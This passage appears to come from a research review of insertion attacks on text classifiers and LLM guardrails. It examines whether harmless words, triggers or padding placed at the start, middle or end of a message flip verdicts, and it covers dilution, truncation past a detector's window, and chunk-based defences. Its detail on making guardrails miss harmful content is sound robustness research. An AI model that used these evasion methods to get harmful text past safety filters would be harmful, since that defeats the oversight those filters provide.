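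Tests of search models also count against this view as a general rule. In *PosIR*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ten embedding models, six of which read from the last token, and found no clear link between a model's sensitivity to position and its readout or type of attention. Most of the models were best at finding information near the start of a document.

Two of the models showed the reverse of what the readout view would suggest. Qwen3-Embedding-8B has a causal mask and a last-token readout, but gives more weight to the start. NV-Embed-v2 has full attention and averages over its tokens, but gives more weight to the end. In documents of at least 1,024 tokens, the Qwen model's gradients peaked sharply at the very beginning and spiked again at the final position. The researchers suspect that the last-token readout causes this second spike. If so, nearness to the readout has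 an effect, but other influences outweigh it in this model.

### What the four views predict

The table compares the predictions for the same harmless words in the two most common kinds of classifier.

| View | Encoder with a [CLS] readout | Decoder with a last-token readout |
|---|---|---|
| The words matter and their place does not | Same effect everywhere | Same effect everywhere |
| The transformer's structure favours early words | No preference from a mask, since there is none | Start strongest, or both ends if residual connections and distance-based encodings offset the mask |
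| Training teaches models to rely on the start | Start strongest if the telling words in training came early | The same |
| Words near the readout have most influence | Start strongest | End strongest |

Both the training view and the readout view predict that start insertions will work best in BERT, so that result can't show which view is right. A decoder trained on messages with the telling words near the start is a better test, because the training view predicts that start insertions will work best on it, while the readout view predicts that end insertions will.

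## Whether the same insertion works better at the start, middle or end

Comparing positions is the most direct way to test the view that the words alone matter, because it is the only one of the four views that rules out any effect of position. Few researchers have made this comparison on a transformer text classifier. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (Xu, Broda and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed figures.

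### Contract clauses with triggers in three places

Xu and colleagues' classifier looks for unfair clauses in terms of service, the contracts that people accept when they join an online platform. A clause is unfair if it makes the balance of rights and duties too unfavourable to the user. Xu and colleagues trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal texts, using clauses labelled by legal experts. The full dataset had 20,417 clauses from 100 contracts, with 40 contracts used for training, 40 for developing the attack and 20 for testing.

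They then ran the gradient search for universal triggers described earlier, using triggers of three, five and eight tokens and searching separately for each position. Each search produced one trigger, which they inserted into every unfair clause in the test set. In one version they excluded special tokens and word fragments, so these triggers consist almost entirely of whole words. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on unfair clauses with these triggers, compared with 80.1% on the unaltered clauses.

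| Length of the trigger | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 58.4% | 60.8% | 62.9% |
| 5 tokens | 37.1% | 46.6% | 48.1% |
| 8 tokens | 13.9% | 19.7% | 22.6% |

The start was the most effective position at every length. With five tokens, the attack success rate was roughly 54% at the start, 42% in the middle and 40% at the end. When the search could also use fragments and special tokens, the start was again the most effective position, leaving accuracies of 56.7%, 31.4% and 12.8% at the three lengths. The middle and the end differed much less from each other. With five tokens in this broader search, the end was slightly more effective, leaving an accuracy of 43.1% against 43.6% for the middle.

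Length mattered more than position. Lengthening the insertion at the end from three to eight whole words lowered the classifier's accuracy by 40 points, while moving an insertion from the end to the start never lowered it by more than 12. An eight-token trigger at the end was also more effective than a five-token trigger at the start.

Xu and colleagues call all these figures accuracies, but the baseline for unfair clauses (80.1) is also the F1 score they report for those clauses, and the baseline for fair clauses (97.7) matches an F1 score too. They may have compared an F1 score before the attack with detection rates after it, which would affect the size of the drops but not the order of the positions.

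They suggest that the start works best because the model may pay more attention to the beginning of a text, but they did not test this. They measured no attention weights and tried no other classifier. The training view and the readout view also both predict the order they found for BERT.

### Different words at every position

The biggest weakness of the comparison is that each position had its own trigger. Suppose the five-token trigger found for the start leaves an accuracy of 37.1% wherever it is placed, and the one found for the end always leaves 48.1%. The table would then look the same even though position had no effect. Xu and colleagues do not report what happens when one of these triggers is moved to another position.

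Six of the nine triggers in the table contain a form of "testify" or "testimony", and these six cover all three positions. Courtroom language seems to push this classifier towards "fair" wherever it appears, which supports the view that the words matter. But similar triggers can still differ in strength, so the overlap doesn't remove the problem.

The number of clauses also limits what the table can show. Only 10.7% of the 3,784 test clauses are unfair, or about 405. At an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is

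$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{405}}\approx 0.024$$

or 2.4 percentage points, and the standard error of a difference between two such figures is about 3.4 points if they come from separate samples. The gap between start and end with three tokens is 4.5 points, only 1.3 standard errors, so chance could easily produce it. The gaps with five tokens (11.0 points) and eight tokens (8.7 points) are both more than three standard errors. The middle and the end never differ by more than about one.

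These calculations are rough. The clauses were the same at every position, so a clause-by-clause comparison would probably be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one. However, the 405 clauses come from only 20 contracts, and clauses from the same contract tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than 405 independent clauses would. The standard errors also ignore chance variation in the search, which produced only one trigger for each combination of length and position.

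Insertion at the start worked best in all six comparisons. If the three positions were equally good and the comparisons independent, this would happen by chance once in 729 times. The comparisons aren't independent, because they share a classifier, a set of clauses and much of their vocabulary, but such a consistent result is still unlikely to be a fluke. It is harder to rule out that the search finds stronger words when it works at the start.

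An insertion in the middle can also split a phrase. In one of the paper's examples, the trigger separates "arising from" from the words that belong with it, so the middle differs from the start and end in more than position. Truncation is unlikely to have distorted the results, because the clauses are mostly single sentences, far shorter than BERT's limit. The classifier should therefore have received insertions at the end, which Tang and Li's models often missed.

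### Eight common words from the training data

Xu and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, in which they took eight words from the training data and inserted the same eight at different positions. They chose the words in two ways. One was pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure that Wallace and colleagues had used. The other was local mutual information (LMI), which multiplies PMI by how often the word and the label occur together:

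$$\text{LMI}(\text{word},\text{label})=p(\text{word},\text{label})\cdot\text{PMI}(\text{word},\text{label})$$

The difference between PMI and LMI matters when almost nine tenths of the clauses are fair. In a set of 10,000 clauses, 8,950 of them fair, a rare word that appears in four clauses, all fair, has a PMI of 0.11 with the fair label. A common word that appears in 1,000 clauses, 960 of them fair, has a lower PMI of 0.07, but its LMI is about 150 times that of the rare word. PMI therefore gives high scores to rare words that may have appeared in fair clauses by chance, such as "berlin" and "android" in this collection, while LMI ranks frequent words such as "information" and "payment" higher.

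The eight words with the highest LMI reduced accuracy from 80% to around 60%, while the eight with the highest PMI reduced it only to around 76%. This may be because LMI favors words that appear often enough in the training data for a classifier to learn from them. Eight ordinary contract words, chosen without access to the classifier, reduced accuracy about as much as three words from the gradient search.

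This experiment could have settled whether position matters for fixed words. Xu and colleagues plot the results by position in an appendix chart, but their text reports only the overall figures and draws no conclusion about position from this experiment. Their claim that the start works best is based on the searched triggers.

Nineteen people, recruited from the researchers' acquaintances, also tried to find the altered sentence among four sentences from a contract. On average, they were 19% faster and 21% more accurate with triggers that could contain word fragments and special tokens than with whole-word triggers. They were fastest when the added words were in the middle, though the sample is too small to say by how much. Middle insertions also had no clear advantage over end insertions against the classifier.

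### The earlier studies cited as agreeing

Xu and colleagues say their result is consistent with two earlier works. One is *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018), in which trivia enthusiasts wrote quiz questions that would defeat a computer but remain easy for people. That paper has little to do with where to insert a trigger, and Xu and colleagues probably meant to cite the universal trigger paper, which has the same first author.

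Even the results from Wallace and colleagues only partly support the idea that insertions work better at the start, because one of the four triggers they moved from the front to the end became stronger.

The other work, a master's thesis on ranking models by Yumeng Wang, does agree. In a related paper, *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022) attacked a BERT model that scores how relevant a document is to a search query. They used a gradient search to choose a few tokens for each document that would push it up or down a list of 100. With five tokens, they compared six positions in web documents: the start, the approximate middle, the end, random places, and the places of the words with the highest and lowest gradients. Changes at the start moved documents much further than changes anywhere else, including at the words to which the score was most sensitive. They kept only the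 opening of documents that exceeded BERT's limit, so the ranker could still read tokens added at the end.

They suspect that BERT rankers treat words at the beginning as more relevant, and leave the question to later work. Here too, the inserted tokens were different for each position. A ranker also has more reason to rely on openings than a classifier of unfair clauses does, because the words that make a clause unfair need not come first. Unlike the classifier's input, the ranker's puts the query first, so the start of the document follows the query rather than [CLS].

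*BERT Rankers are Brittle* also hints that some words work in more than one position. The token "acceptable" turned up repeatedly among those that lowered a document's rank when added at the start, and again when the search replaced words at the most sensitive positions. This fits the idea that words carry an effect with them. However, the researchers found that the recurring tokens were not frequent in the documents and had no strong statistical link with relevance, which does not fit the simplest version of that idea, that the effect comes from word counts in the training data.

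*Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search* (2024) adds that irrelevant passages inserted into documents can have very different effects on rank depending on where they are placed. It is less certain that position matters as much in a detector as it does in neural search.

### Single punctuation marks

*Punctuation-level Attack* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested one of the smallest possible insertions, a single punctuation mark, on six encoder models. Two models judged whether a sentence was grammatical, two judged whether a pair of questions meant the same thing, and two judged how a pair of sentences were related. Trying every mark in every position changed between 47% and 94% of the verdicts. These rates are high partly because the average text offered between 363 and 1,161 combinations of mark and position, and only one had to succeed.

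The paper's theory implies that early insertions should do the most harm. A mark inserted at position $i$ of a text with $n$ tokens pushes all later tokens back by one position, and Wang and colleagues count $n-i+2$ disturbed tokens. By this count, a mark inserted in a twelve-token sentence disturbs thirteen tokens at the first position and two at the last.

Their own results show the opposite pattern. An appendix table divides each text into thirds and gives 25.5% for insertions in the first third, 38.8% in the middle and 35.7% in the last. These numbers are almost certainly shares of all successful attacks, although the table labels them fooling rates. Every row adds up to 100%, and the figures for deleted punctuation reach 43%, which can't be a fooling rate because deletions never changed more than 9% of any model's verdicts. If each third of a text had the same number of possible insertion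 points, an insertion in the middle third was about one and a half times as likely to succeed as one in the first.

This comparison avoids one problem in the contract study, because the same marks were available in every slot. However, a comma in the middle of a sentence can make it ungrammatical, and then the grammar models were right to change their verdict. For models that take two texts as input, the "middle" may be near the boundary between them. The table also combines results from several models and tasks. It doesn't support a general advantage for the start in encoders, but it is weak evidence that inserted words work best in the middle.

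### Next to the decisive phrase

In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) chose insertion positions based on the text's content rather than on whether they fell at the start, middle or end. They first looked for the phrases that contributed most to the verdict, using gradients or blanking out one word at a time. For one description of a television series, the classifier's confidence in the correct label (film) was 95.5%. Blanking out "television" lowered it to 53.3%, and blanking out "British" to 68.6%.

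Liang and colleagues then placed words typical of another class beside these decisive phrases. In their most striking example, the classifier labeled a text about a stock exchange as a company with 99.7% confidence. When they added one word just before the decisive phrase, it labeled the text as a building with 88.6% confidence.

The classifier was a convolutional network, which examines short stretches of characters, so a word next to the decisive phrase can fall within the same stretch. Transformers have no such fixed stretches, though a positional encoding that favours nearby tokens could have a similar effect. Liang and colleagues did not test the same word in other positions, so it might have worked just as well at the start. Their examples were made by hand, and only 6 of the 26 listed in their main evaluation relied on insertions alone. The others also changed or removed some of the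 original words.

Still, if nearness to the decisive phrase matters, the usual comparison of positions groups different conditions together. The middle of a long message might be far from anything suspicious, so averaging all the "middle" results could hide a strong effect. The same problem applies to the start, which is next to the decisive phrase in some messages and far from it in others.

### Newer tests on models without a causal mask

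Tests from 2025 and 2026 show no consistent preference either. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) found that in decoders, changes near the end affected the next word most, the opposite of the order in LEGAL-BERT. Results for models without a causal mask are mixed.

Kornhardt and colleagues ran their shuffling test on one such model, Dream-7B, as well as on the three decoders that had reacted strongly only to changes at the start. In Dream-7B, the distance between the collections rose from 2.49 to 4.50 after shuffling at the start and to 4.62 after shuffling at the end, so changes at the start no longer had a larger effect. Both the structural view and the readout view predict this, because Dream-7B has no mask and no single readout token. But Dream-7B was not trained as a classifier, and the test shuffled words rather than adding them.

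Lavoie and colleagues found the opposite in models that match captions to images. They cut each caption to its first two sentences, then swapped the two. The swap changed neither the words nor the length of the shortened caption, but it made all four text encoders less accurate. The largest drop was 8.5% in SigLIP2, which has no causal mask. In the SigLIP models, the swap cancelled the benefit of having a second sentence. These models therefore seem to need the summary sentence at the beginning.

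*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined ordinary BERT and ModernBERT classifiers trained to recognise causal statements, both with an F1 above 0.98. It used attribution methods, which estimate how much each word contributed to a verdict. For BERT, these estimates slightly favoured the last sentence, while ModernBERT showed less of a preference overall. The result can't directly contradict Xu and colleagues, because the methods sometimes disagreed with one another and they estimate contributions rather than measure changes in the verdict. But it does make it harder to believe that every BERT classifier favours the start.

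Differences in training could cause this disagreement, as they did in Yu and colleagues' ModernBERT models. But the experiments also used different tasks and measures and changed different things, and any of these differences could matter as much.

### How to run the comparison properly

A sound test would begin with fixed words. Researchers would choose several short insertions before looking at any results and place each one in every slot. They could also include searched triggers, provided that a trigger found for the start is tried at the middle and end as well. With $y_{w,s}$ as the average change in the logit when words $w$ stand in slot $s$, the results split into four parts:

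$$y_{w,s}=\mu+\alpha_w+\beta_s+\gamma_{w,s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_w$ is the effect of the words and $\beta_s$ is the effect of the slot. The last term, $\gamma_{w,s}$, is the additional effect of combining particular words with a particular slot. If position does not matter, both $\beta_s$ and $\gamma_{w,s}$ should be close to zero. A large $\gamma_{w,s}$ would mean that different words work best in different places, so there is no single best position.

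Inserting random words at the same positions would show how much of the effect comes from adding any text at all. Suppose the chosen words lower the spam logit by 2.0 at the start and 1.4 at the end, while random words lower it by 0.7 and 0.1. The chosen words lower it by 1.3 more than random words do at both positions, so the start's advantage doesn't come from their meaning.

The comparison works only if the control uses the same positions as the tested insertion. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) compares commas and similar tokens in selected places with an equal number of random content words in random places. The paper acknowledges that the difference partly reflects position as well as the tokens. Its equal numbers and paired tests are worth copying without the random placement.

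Comparing positions also requires insertions with the same number of tokens, because the amount of added text itself has a large effect. Shang and colleagues ran their phishing test on a second BERT detector, using five amounts of padding.

| Share of the final email that was padding | Words added to a 100-word email | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.858 |
| 20% | 25 | 0.793 |
| 40% | 67 | 0.708 |
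| 60% | 150 | 0.700 |
| 80% | 400 | 0.685 |

The first 67 inserted words caused most of the damage, and the next 333 added little. Comparing an insertion at the end with a slightly longer one at the start could therefore make an effect of length look like an effect of position, especially when both are short. Matching their word counts isn't enough to rule this out, since a rare word may consist of several tokens.

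Every altered text must fit within the model's length limit, or truncation will remove the end insertion in one condition and part of the original message in another. Padding in front of a text also needs care because it shifts the positions of the real tokens. Kasa and colleagues point out that this shift generally changes the input of models with sine-wave position encodings, as it does with learned absolute encodings, unless the program numbers only the real tokens.

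Insertion points should fall between sentences where possible, so that a middle insertion doesn't break a phrase. Researchers should also record how far each point is from the harmful phrase that determines the verdict, and include messages where that phrase comes early, in the middle or late. Otherwise, insertions at the start could appear to work better only because they are next to the harmful phrase. Training the same classifier several times would show whether the effect of position is stable or an accident of one run.

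Finally, the analysis should compare positions message by message. Suppose a detector correctly flags 400 spam messages. The same words change 120 verdicts at the start and 100 at the end, and 85 of these messages change in both cases. Treated as two separate samples, the rates are 30% and 25%, and the difference of 5 points has a standard error of 3.2, which is weak evidence. But 35 messages changed only with the start insertion and 15 only with the end insertion. A paired analysis uses these 50 messages, and its standard error is

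$$\frac{\sqrt{(35+15)-(35-15)^2/400}}{400}=\frac{7}{400}$$

or 1.75 points. The same difference is now almost three standard errors from zero.

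## Whether prepended text works by pushing the harmful part back

Harmless words at the start of a message add evidence for the harmless label, as they would anywhere, but they also move every original word to a later position. If start insertions work better than end insertions on some detector, this displacement could be the reason. The four views differ on whether it matters. On the view that only the words matter, moving the harmful part back changes nothing. On both the structural and training views, the harmful part should lose influence when other text takes its place at the front. On the readout view, displacement should weaken the harmful part in a BERT classifier that reads from [CLS], but not in a decoder that reads from the last token.

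### Separating displacement from the added words

Inserting the same words at the start of a message or at the end produces two versions with the same words and length. The difference between their results does not measure only the effect of moving the original words, because the inserted words are in different places too. Researchers therefore need a third condition that moves the original words without adding any.

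| Change | Adds harmless words | Moves the original words later | Can push them past the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words inserted at the start | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same words inserted at the end | Yes | No | No |
| Higher position numbers, no new words | No | Yes | No |

Suppose 40 harmless tokens lower the spam logit by 1.5 at the start and by 0.9 at the end, while raising the position numbers by 40 lowers it by 0.4. Displacement then accounts for about two thirds of the 0.6 difference. The rest would come from the added words having more effect at the start, or from the two changes reinforcing each other.

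Sinha and colleagues used the third method on models with learned absolute encodings. They raised the position number of every word in a sentence by the same amount without changing the sentence. They kept the opening token at its usual position, as happens when text is inserted at the start. GPT-2, OPT and BART were much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones at later positions, while RoBERTa was less affected. They also trained classifiers on three tasks with the text shifted by 0, 100, 200 or 300 positions, then tested them at each shift. Average performance fell whenever the shift in testing differed from the one in training.

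In padding experiments on GPT-2 classifiers, Kasa and colleagues found that displacement can overturn confident verdicts as well as close ones. Padding changed none of their BERT classifiers' verdicts, but it came after the text, so the real words kept their position numbers. This result is therefore not evidence that BERT tolerates displacement.

Neither study shows that displacement favours the harmless label. Displacement gives the model an unfamiliar input, which could push the verdict either way, but a sender trying to get past a detector needs "spam" to become "not spam". A test on a detector should therefore report how often displacement causes that change and how often it causes the reverse.

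### Why blank padding is not always neutral

Another way to move text without adding evidence is to insert tokens and hide them from attention. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) did this with Llama and Mistral models, placing hidden tokens between a piece of evidence and the question about it. It reports that performance fell by at least 7.9% with 30,000 hidden tokens, and concludes that length itself lowers performance.

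In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes this conclusion. In Liu's main task, a model had to find a four-digit code stated once in a long text. With about 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code in 96% to 99% of cases. When Liu hid the same filler from attention but kept the position numbers, accuracy dropped to between 48% and 54%. Liu attributes the drop to the long gaps in positions left by hiding the filler, which did not occur in the model's training.

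Whitespace can lower accuracy more than other filler does. On multiple-choice exam questions, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, 53.9% with that text hidden and 36.0% with whitespace. A researcher who used whitespace to measure the effect of displacement would greatly overstate it.

These results are consistent with the finding that padding in front of a text changed no verdicts in Qwen3. Such padding leaves the words of the text as close together as before, while hidden filler in the middle puts thousands of positions between the evidence and the question. Inserting text at the start of a message resembles padding in front, except that many current detectors put their instructions before the message, so the insertion moves the message away from the instructions.

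### Harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third

Another approach is to keep the length fixed and move the harmful part. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested LLaMA-3, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, without further training. They joined harmful and harmless sentences from three collections, one each for hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, into inputs of 1,500 tokens. A quarter of each input was harmful. They placed the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third, or spread them throughout, and ran 128 trials per setting.

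Length and the share of harmful text were the same for every position, so dilution can't explain any difference between positions. The harmful sentences filled about 375 of the 500 tokens in their third.

LLaMA-3's recall, the share of harmful sentences it found, was highest when they were at the beginning and lowest when they were at the end. Qwen-2.5 followed the same pattern. Mistral did slightly better when the harmful sentences were in the middle than at the beginning on two of the three collections, offensive language and toxic comments. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that this comes from Mistral's sliding window, which limits each token's attention to a stretch of recent tokens. That is unlikely, because the window in the original Mistral 7B covered 4,096 tokens, far more than the whole input. Ghorbanpour and Fraser show the results by position only in charts, so the differences are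 hard to quantify.

Pushing harmful sentences towards the end therefore made them harder for these models to find. This result also counts against the readout view, because all three models are decoders that choose each word of their answer from the last token's vector.

However, the task was quite different from spam detection. The models had to list the numbers of the harmful sentences in ascending order. A list that stops too early leaves out the last sentences, so low recall at the end could partly reflect how the models write lists. A detector that gives one verdict would not have this problem.

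To give a correct single verdict, a model also needs to detect only one of the harmful sentences. At about 30 tokens per sentence, each input contained about a dozen of them. Suppose recall falls from 80% at the beginning to 60% at the end. Even at 60%, if detections are independent, a model would miss all twelve in only about one in 60,000 inputs ($0.4^{12}$). The same fall in recall would matter far more for messages with one harmful sentence, because the share missed would double from 20% to 40%.

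The inputs were also lists of unrelated sentences, which let the researchers control each factor separately. Ghorbanpour and Fraser point out that this may make the task easier than tracking harmful content through a connected text. Because the sentences were unrelated, the harmless ones also gave no context that could change how a model classifies the harmful ones.

### Adding harmless sentences without moving the harmful ones to one place

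In a separate test, Ghorbanpour and Fraser spread a fixed number of harmful sentences throughout the text and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200. As they added more, all three models found fewer of the harmful sentences, and a smaller share of the sentences they flagged was harmful.

The models still flagged roughly the right number of sentences; their errors were more in which sentences they flagged than in how many. For example, if an input has 10 harmful sentences among 200 and a model flags 10 sentences but only 6 correctly, its count is right but it has missed 40% of the harmful sentences.

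This pattern could come from dilution or from the number of judgments, since every added sentence was also another item to judge. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) tested text length and item count separately on tasks where a model processes many items at once. Adding irrelevant text lengthened the average item from about 136 to 326 tokens, but success rates stayed broadly similar when the number of items was the same. Some of the loss in the sentence-listing test may therefore come from having to make many decisions, which a detector that gives a single verdict doesn't have to do.

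### Long inputs and a single verdict

The closest evidence for detectors comes from guardrails, models that screen what goes into a language model or comes out of it. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guardrails on texts of 256 to 32,768 words. Each text contained one passage, harmful or harmless, surrounded by Wikipedia text that some of these guardrails had already accepted as safe. For comparison, they also made texts of the same lengths by repeating a harmful passage.

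| What filled the text | Harmful texts detected at 256 words | At 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text around one harmful passage | 76.0% | 25.1% |
| Copies of the harmful passage | 85.4% | 67.5% |

The detection rate fell by 51 points with harmless filler and by 18 with repeated harmful text. Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the drop comes from dilution and less from length alone. But the repeated texts also began with harmful content, so they removed displacement along with dilution, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

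Results by position are a better test of whether displacement is the main cause. The researchers put all the filler after the harmful passage (an end insertion), put the same amount before it (a start insertion), or split it between the two sides. If displacement were the main cause, detection should fall steadily as the passage moves back. For user prompts, detection was instead better with the passage at either end than in the middle, and the average advantage of the ends grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384.

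In a language model's responses, detection was best at every length when the harmful passage came at the start, and it was no better at the end than in the middle. Chen and colleagues think that guardrails check both ends of a prompt for signs of danger but mainly the opening of a response, though they did not test this. At 256 words, the length closest to an ordinary message, detection in responses was only 0.1 points better at the ends than in the middle, so position seems to matter much less in short texts.

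Attention measurements suggest that dilution plays a role. In the six guardrails examined, the harmful passage received between a third and a fifth as much attention at 32,768 words as at 256. In texts of 8,192 words or more, hiding the filler with an attention mask raised the detection rate from 47.8% to 70.2%. Such masks normally leave position numbers unchanged, so the passage probably stayed just as far back. Much of the lost detection still returned, which suggests that the visible filler did more harm than the late position.

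When the researchers instead hid the harmful passage and showed an equal amount of filler, the guardrails still labeled 24.0% of the texts unsafe. Some apparent detections in long texts may therefore have little to do with the harmful passage.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) compares five guardrails' verdicts on harmful requests with and without harmless Wikipedia passages added. Adding five passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. A single passage caused most of the changes, so the researchers infer that length is not the main cause. Dilution is still possible, though, because one passage of at least 1,000 characters already makes a one-sentence request a small part of the input.

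When the researchers added passages to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, most of the changed verdicts became correct, so the added text pushed verdicts towards "safe" whether the request was harmful or not. Displacement doesn't explain this consistent direction, but we would expect it if guardrails treat encyclopaedic text as evidence of safety. She and colleagues also suggest that models may default to "safe" when the input becomes more complex, which resembles the earlier toy detector with a negative $b$. They didn't vary the position of the passages, so their study can't rule out an additional effect of position.

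Larger and newer models may resist harmless filler better. Of the guardrails that Chen and colleagues tested, the largest, with 20 billion parameters, declined least, from detecting 83.7% at 256 words to 68.9% at 32,768. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six current systems on harmful requests with 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of harmless text added before, after or around them. Each system missed at most 5% of the requests it had caught without the padding, including when GPT-6 Astra was the judge. Several of these systems change about that many verdicts when given the same input twice.

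Li and colleagues call the result inconclusive because nearly all the requests were so clearly harmful that they scored far from the threshold. A shift in score could therefore have gone unnoticed. On phishing emails, they found that added text still changed many correct verdicts from some general language models acting as judges and from a purpose-built safety classifier.

### When the harmful part falls outside the window

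Displacement has a much simpler effect when it pushes the harmful passage past the model's length limit. Suppose a detector reads only the first 512 tokens of a message. A 480-token message fits, and its harmful passage runs from token 455 to 475. If 60 harmless tokens are added at the start, the passage runs from token 515 to 535, so the detector never receives it. Adding the same 60 tokens at the end would leave the passage in place, and truncation would remove only harmless text.

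| Harmless tokens in front | Position of the 21-token passage | Passage tokens the detector receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 455–475 | 21 |
| 30 | 485–505 | 21 |
| 45 | 500–520 | 13 |
| 60 | 515–535 | 0 |

BERT also uses two of its 512 places for [CLS] and [SEP], so the real cut comes two tokens earlier.

A learned preference for early text can lower the score of a late passage by varying amounts, sometimes without changing the verdict, and different training can weaken it. Truncation removes the whole passage before the model receives it, so no training can recover the missing words. Truncation can happen whether or not the model prefers any position, so it is compatible with all four views.

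Two checks can distinguish these causes. The first is to replace the late passage with harmless text of the same length. If truncation has removed the passage, the score stays exactly the same, but if the classifier gives late words less weight, the score usually changes slightly. The second is to lengthen the insertion one token at a time. In the example, truncation has no effect up to 37 tokens, then gradually removes the passage until none is left at 58. The effect of a learned preference would not be expected to change abruptly at those lengths.

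Truncation is a likely cause of the advantage Tang and Li found for inserting text at the start, because even a short insertion would have pushed much of the message out of their models' 32-token window. It may also explain why detection in Chen and colleagues' tests fell from 55.5% at 16,384 words to 31.3% at 32,768 when all the filler came first. English text usually has more tokens than words, so the longest prompts would have exceeded a window of 32,768 tokens. But cutting off the end can't explain why two guardrails missed nearly everything at 8,192 to 16,384 words even when the harmful passage came first.

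Some moderation models still have short windows. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier for detecting attempts to inject instructions, reads 512 tokens at a time. Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma have windows of about 8,000 tokens. She et al. excluded Llama Guard 2 from their tests with eight or more added documents because most of the inputs exceeded its window. By comparison, Jev, a safety judge that Li et al. tested in 2026, accepts 64,000 tokens.

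A classifier may also see only a small part of each text because of how developers assembled the system around it. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a chain of filters in which one guard received so little text that a harmless 96-character wrapper filled almost all of its input. Adding the wrapper cut the whole chain's false alarm rate on harmless texts from 21% to 3%, partly because the guard received so little of the original text. For harmful texts, the wrapper raised the detection rate more often than it lowered it, because other filters in the chain reacted to the wrapper.

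Developers can avoid this kind of loss by scoring a long message in pieces that together cover all of it.

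## Which defences work and what they say about the cause

If a defence removes one suspected cause and harmless words then stop changing verdicts, that is evidence for the cause. But most defences change several things at once, and researchers usually test them against only one kind of insertion, so even a defence that works may not show why the inserted words changed the verdict.

### Scoring a message in pieces

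A detector can apply the rule "flag the message if any part of it is harmful" directly, by splitting the message and scoring each piece. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, built spam filters this way. In multiple-instance learning, each training example is a collection of pieces, and only the whole collection has a label. If piece $j$ has a spam probability of $p_j$, the probability for the message is

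$$P(\text{spam})=1-\prod_j(1-p_j)$$

Suppose the spam in a message forms one piece with a spam probability of 0.9, and the sender adds harmless text that forms a second piece with a spam probability of 0.05. The combined score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.905, slightly higher than before. A new piece can never lower the score, so harmless words help the sender only if they land in the same piece as the spam.

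How the message is split is therefore crucial. The simplest method cuts it in half. Another sorts the words into three groups (typical of spam, typical of legitimate mail, and neutral), wherever they appear in the message. Two more compare the message with average spam and average legitimate mail. The researchers used 36,674 emails in date order, training on each batch and testing on the next. They appended up to 500 words typical of legitimate mail to half the spam messages. The table shows recall, the share of spam caught, with thresholds set so that 90% of flagged messages were spam.

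| Filter | No added words | 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Split by type of word | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Split in half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Logistic regression, no splitting | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Naive Bayes, no splitting | 0.984 | 0.500 |

Half of the spam contained no added words, so a recall near 0.5 means that a filter missed almost everything in the other half.

Cutting messages in half worked well against up to about 50 added words. Jorgensen and colleagues believe that longer blocks extended into the half with the spam. When they spread 500 words through the message, recall fell further, to 0.506. The underlying filter ignores word order, so position mattered only because the messages were cut.

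Splitting words by type avoids this problem. In a further test, the researchers discarded the neutral and legitimate groups. Added words then had no effect, but recall never rose above 0.757, so a filter can't simply ignore harmless words. These words are useful evidence in ordinary mail, and attackers exploit this by inserting them. This fits the view that the words matter, though only for filters that count words.

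In a transformer, splitting the message into pieces would remove several suspected causes at once, because each piece would contain less harmless text, start at the first position and fit within the length limit. To isolate the effect of displacement, researchers could score the same pieces twice, once with new position numbers and once with the original ones.

### The price of many chances to be wrong

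Every extra piece is another chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags a harmless message of ten pieces with a probability of

$$1-0.99^{10}\approx 0.096$$

or 9.6%. Pieces of one message tend to resemble each other, so their errors often coincide and the real rate would probably lie between 1% and 9.6%. To guarantee about 1% for the whole message, the developer would have to cut the rate per piece to about 0.1%, and the stricter threshold would let more harmful pieces through.

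The guardrails that Chen and colleagues tested missed far more harmful passages in texts of 32,768 words than in texts of 256, which suggests that splitting long texts and checking each piece would help. But splitting also causes many more false alarms when the text is long. A text of 32,768 words contains 128 pieces of 256 words. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces, and these errors were independent, it would flag at least one piece in 72% of harmless texts of that length.

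Splitting can also hide harm that depends on several parts of a message. One paragraph may introduce the sender as an employee of the reader's bank, and a later one may ask for a code that has just arrived by text message. Either paragraph could appear in a legitimate email, but together they suggest fraud. Overlapping the pieces helps if the two parts are close together. With pieces of 512 tokens that start every 256 tokens, any passage of up to 257 tokens fits entirely within at least one piece. However, a 4,096-token message needs 15 pieces instead of 8, and parts too far apart to fit in one piece are still scored separately. A detector could score the whole message as well as its pieces, but this adds another chance of a false alarm.

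### Training on altered messages

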